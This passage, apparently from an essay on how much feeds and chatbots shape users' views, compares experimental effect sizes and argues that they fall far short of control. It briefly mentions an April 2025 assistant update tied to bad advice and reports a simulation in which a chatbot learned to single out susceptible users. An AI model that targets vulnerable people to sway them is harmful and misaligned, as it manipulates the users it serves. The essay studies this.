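Small average effects can matter when a system has enough users. If the April 2025 update had led one weekly user in 100,000 to act on a piece of bad advice, 5,000 people would have done so. Assistants can tailor an argument to one person, so their effects could be larger than those in the feed experiments, but the experiments don't show that they are. The one-point shift that Cheng and colleagues found was in people's views of their own conflicts, minutes after discussing them. It is hardly comparable with a change in a political attitude measured after seven weeks.

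None of these experiments comes close to showing that feeds or chatbots control the public, in the sense of reliably producing a chosen result in chosen people. The shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X is one of the larger effects on attitudes. It means that a random person who switched to the ranked feed would hold more conservative opinions than a random person who stayed on the chronological feed about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the feed had no effect. Party loyalties didn't detectably move, and nobody has shown that X's system was optimizing for the change.

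As in the YouTube experiments, a small average effect can hide large changes in a few people. To find such changes, testers will have to look for the susceptible users first, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to do.
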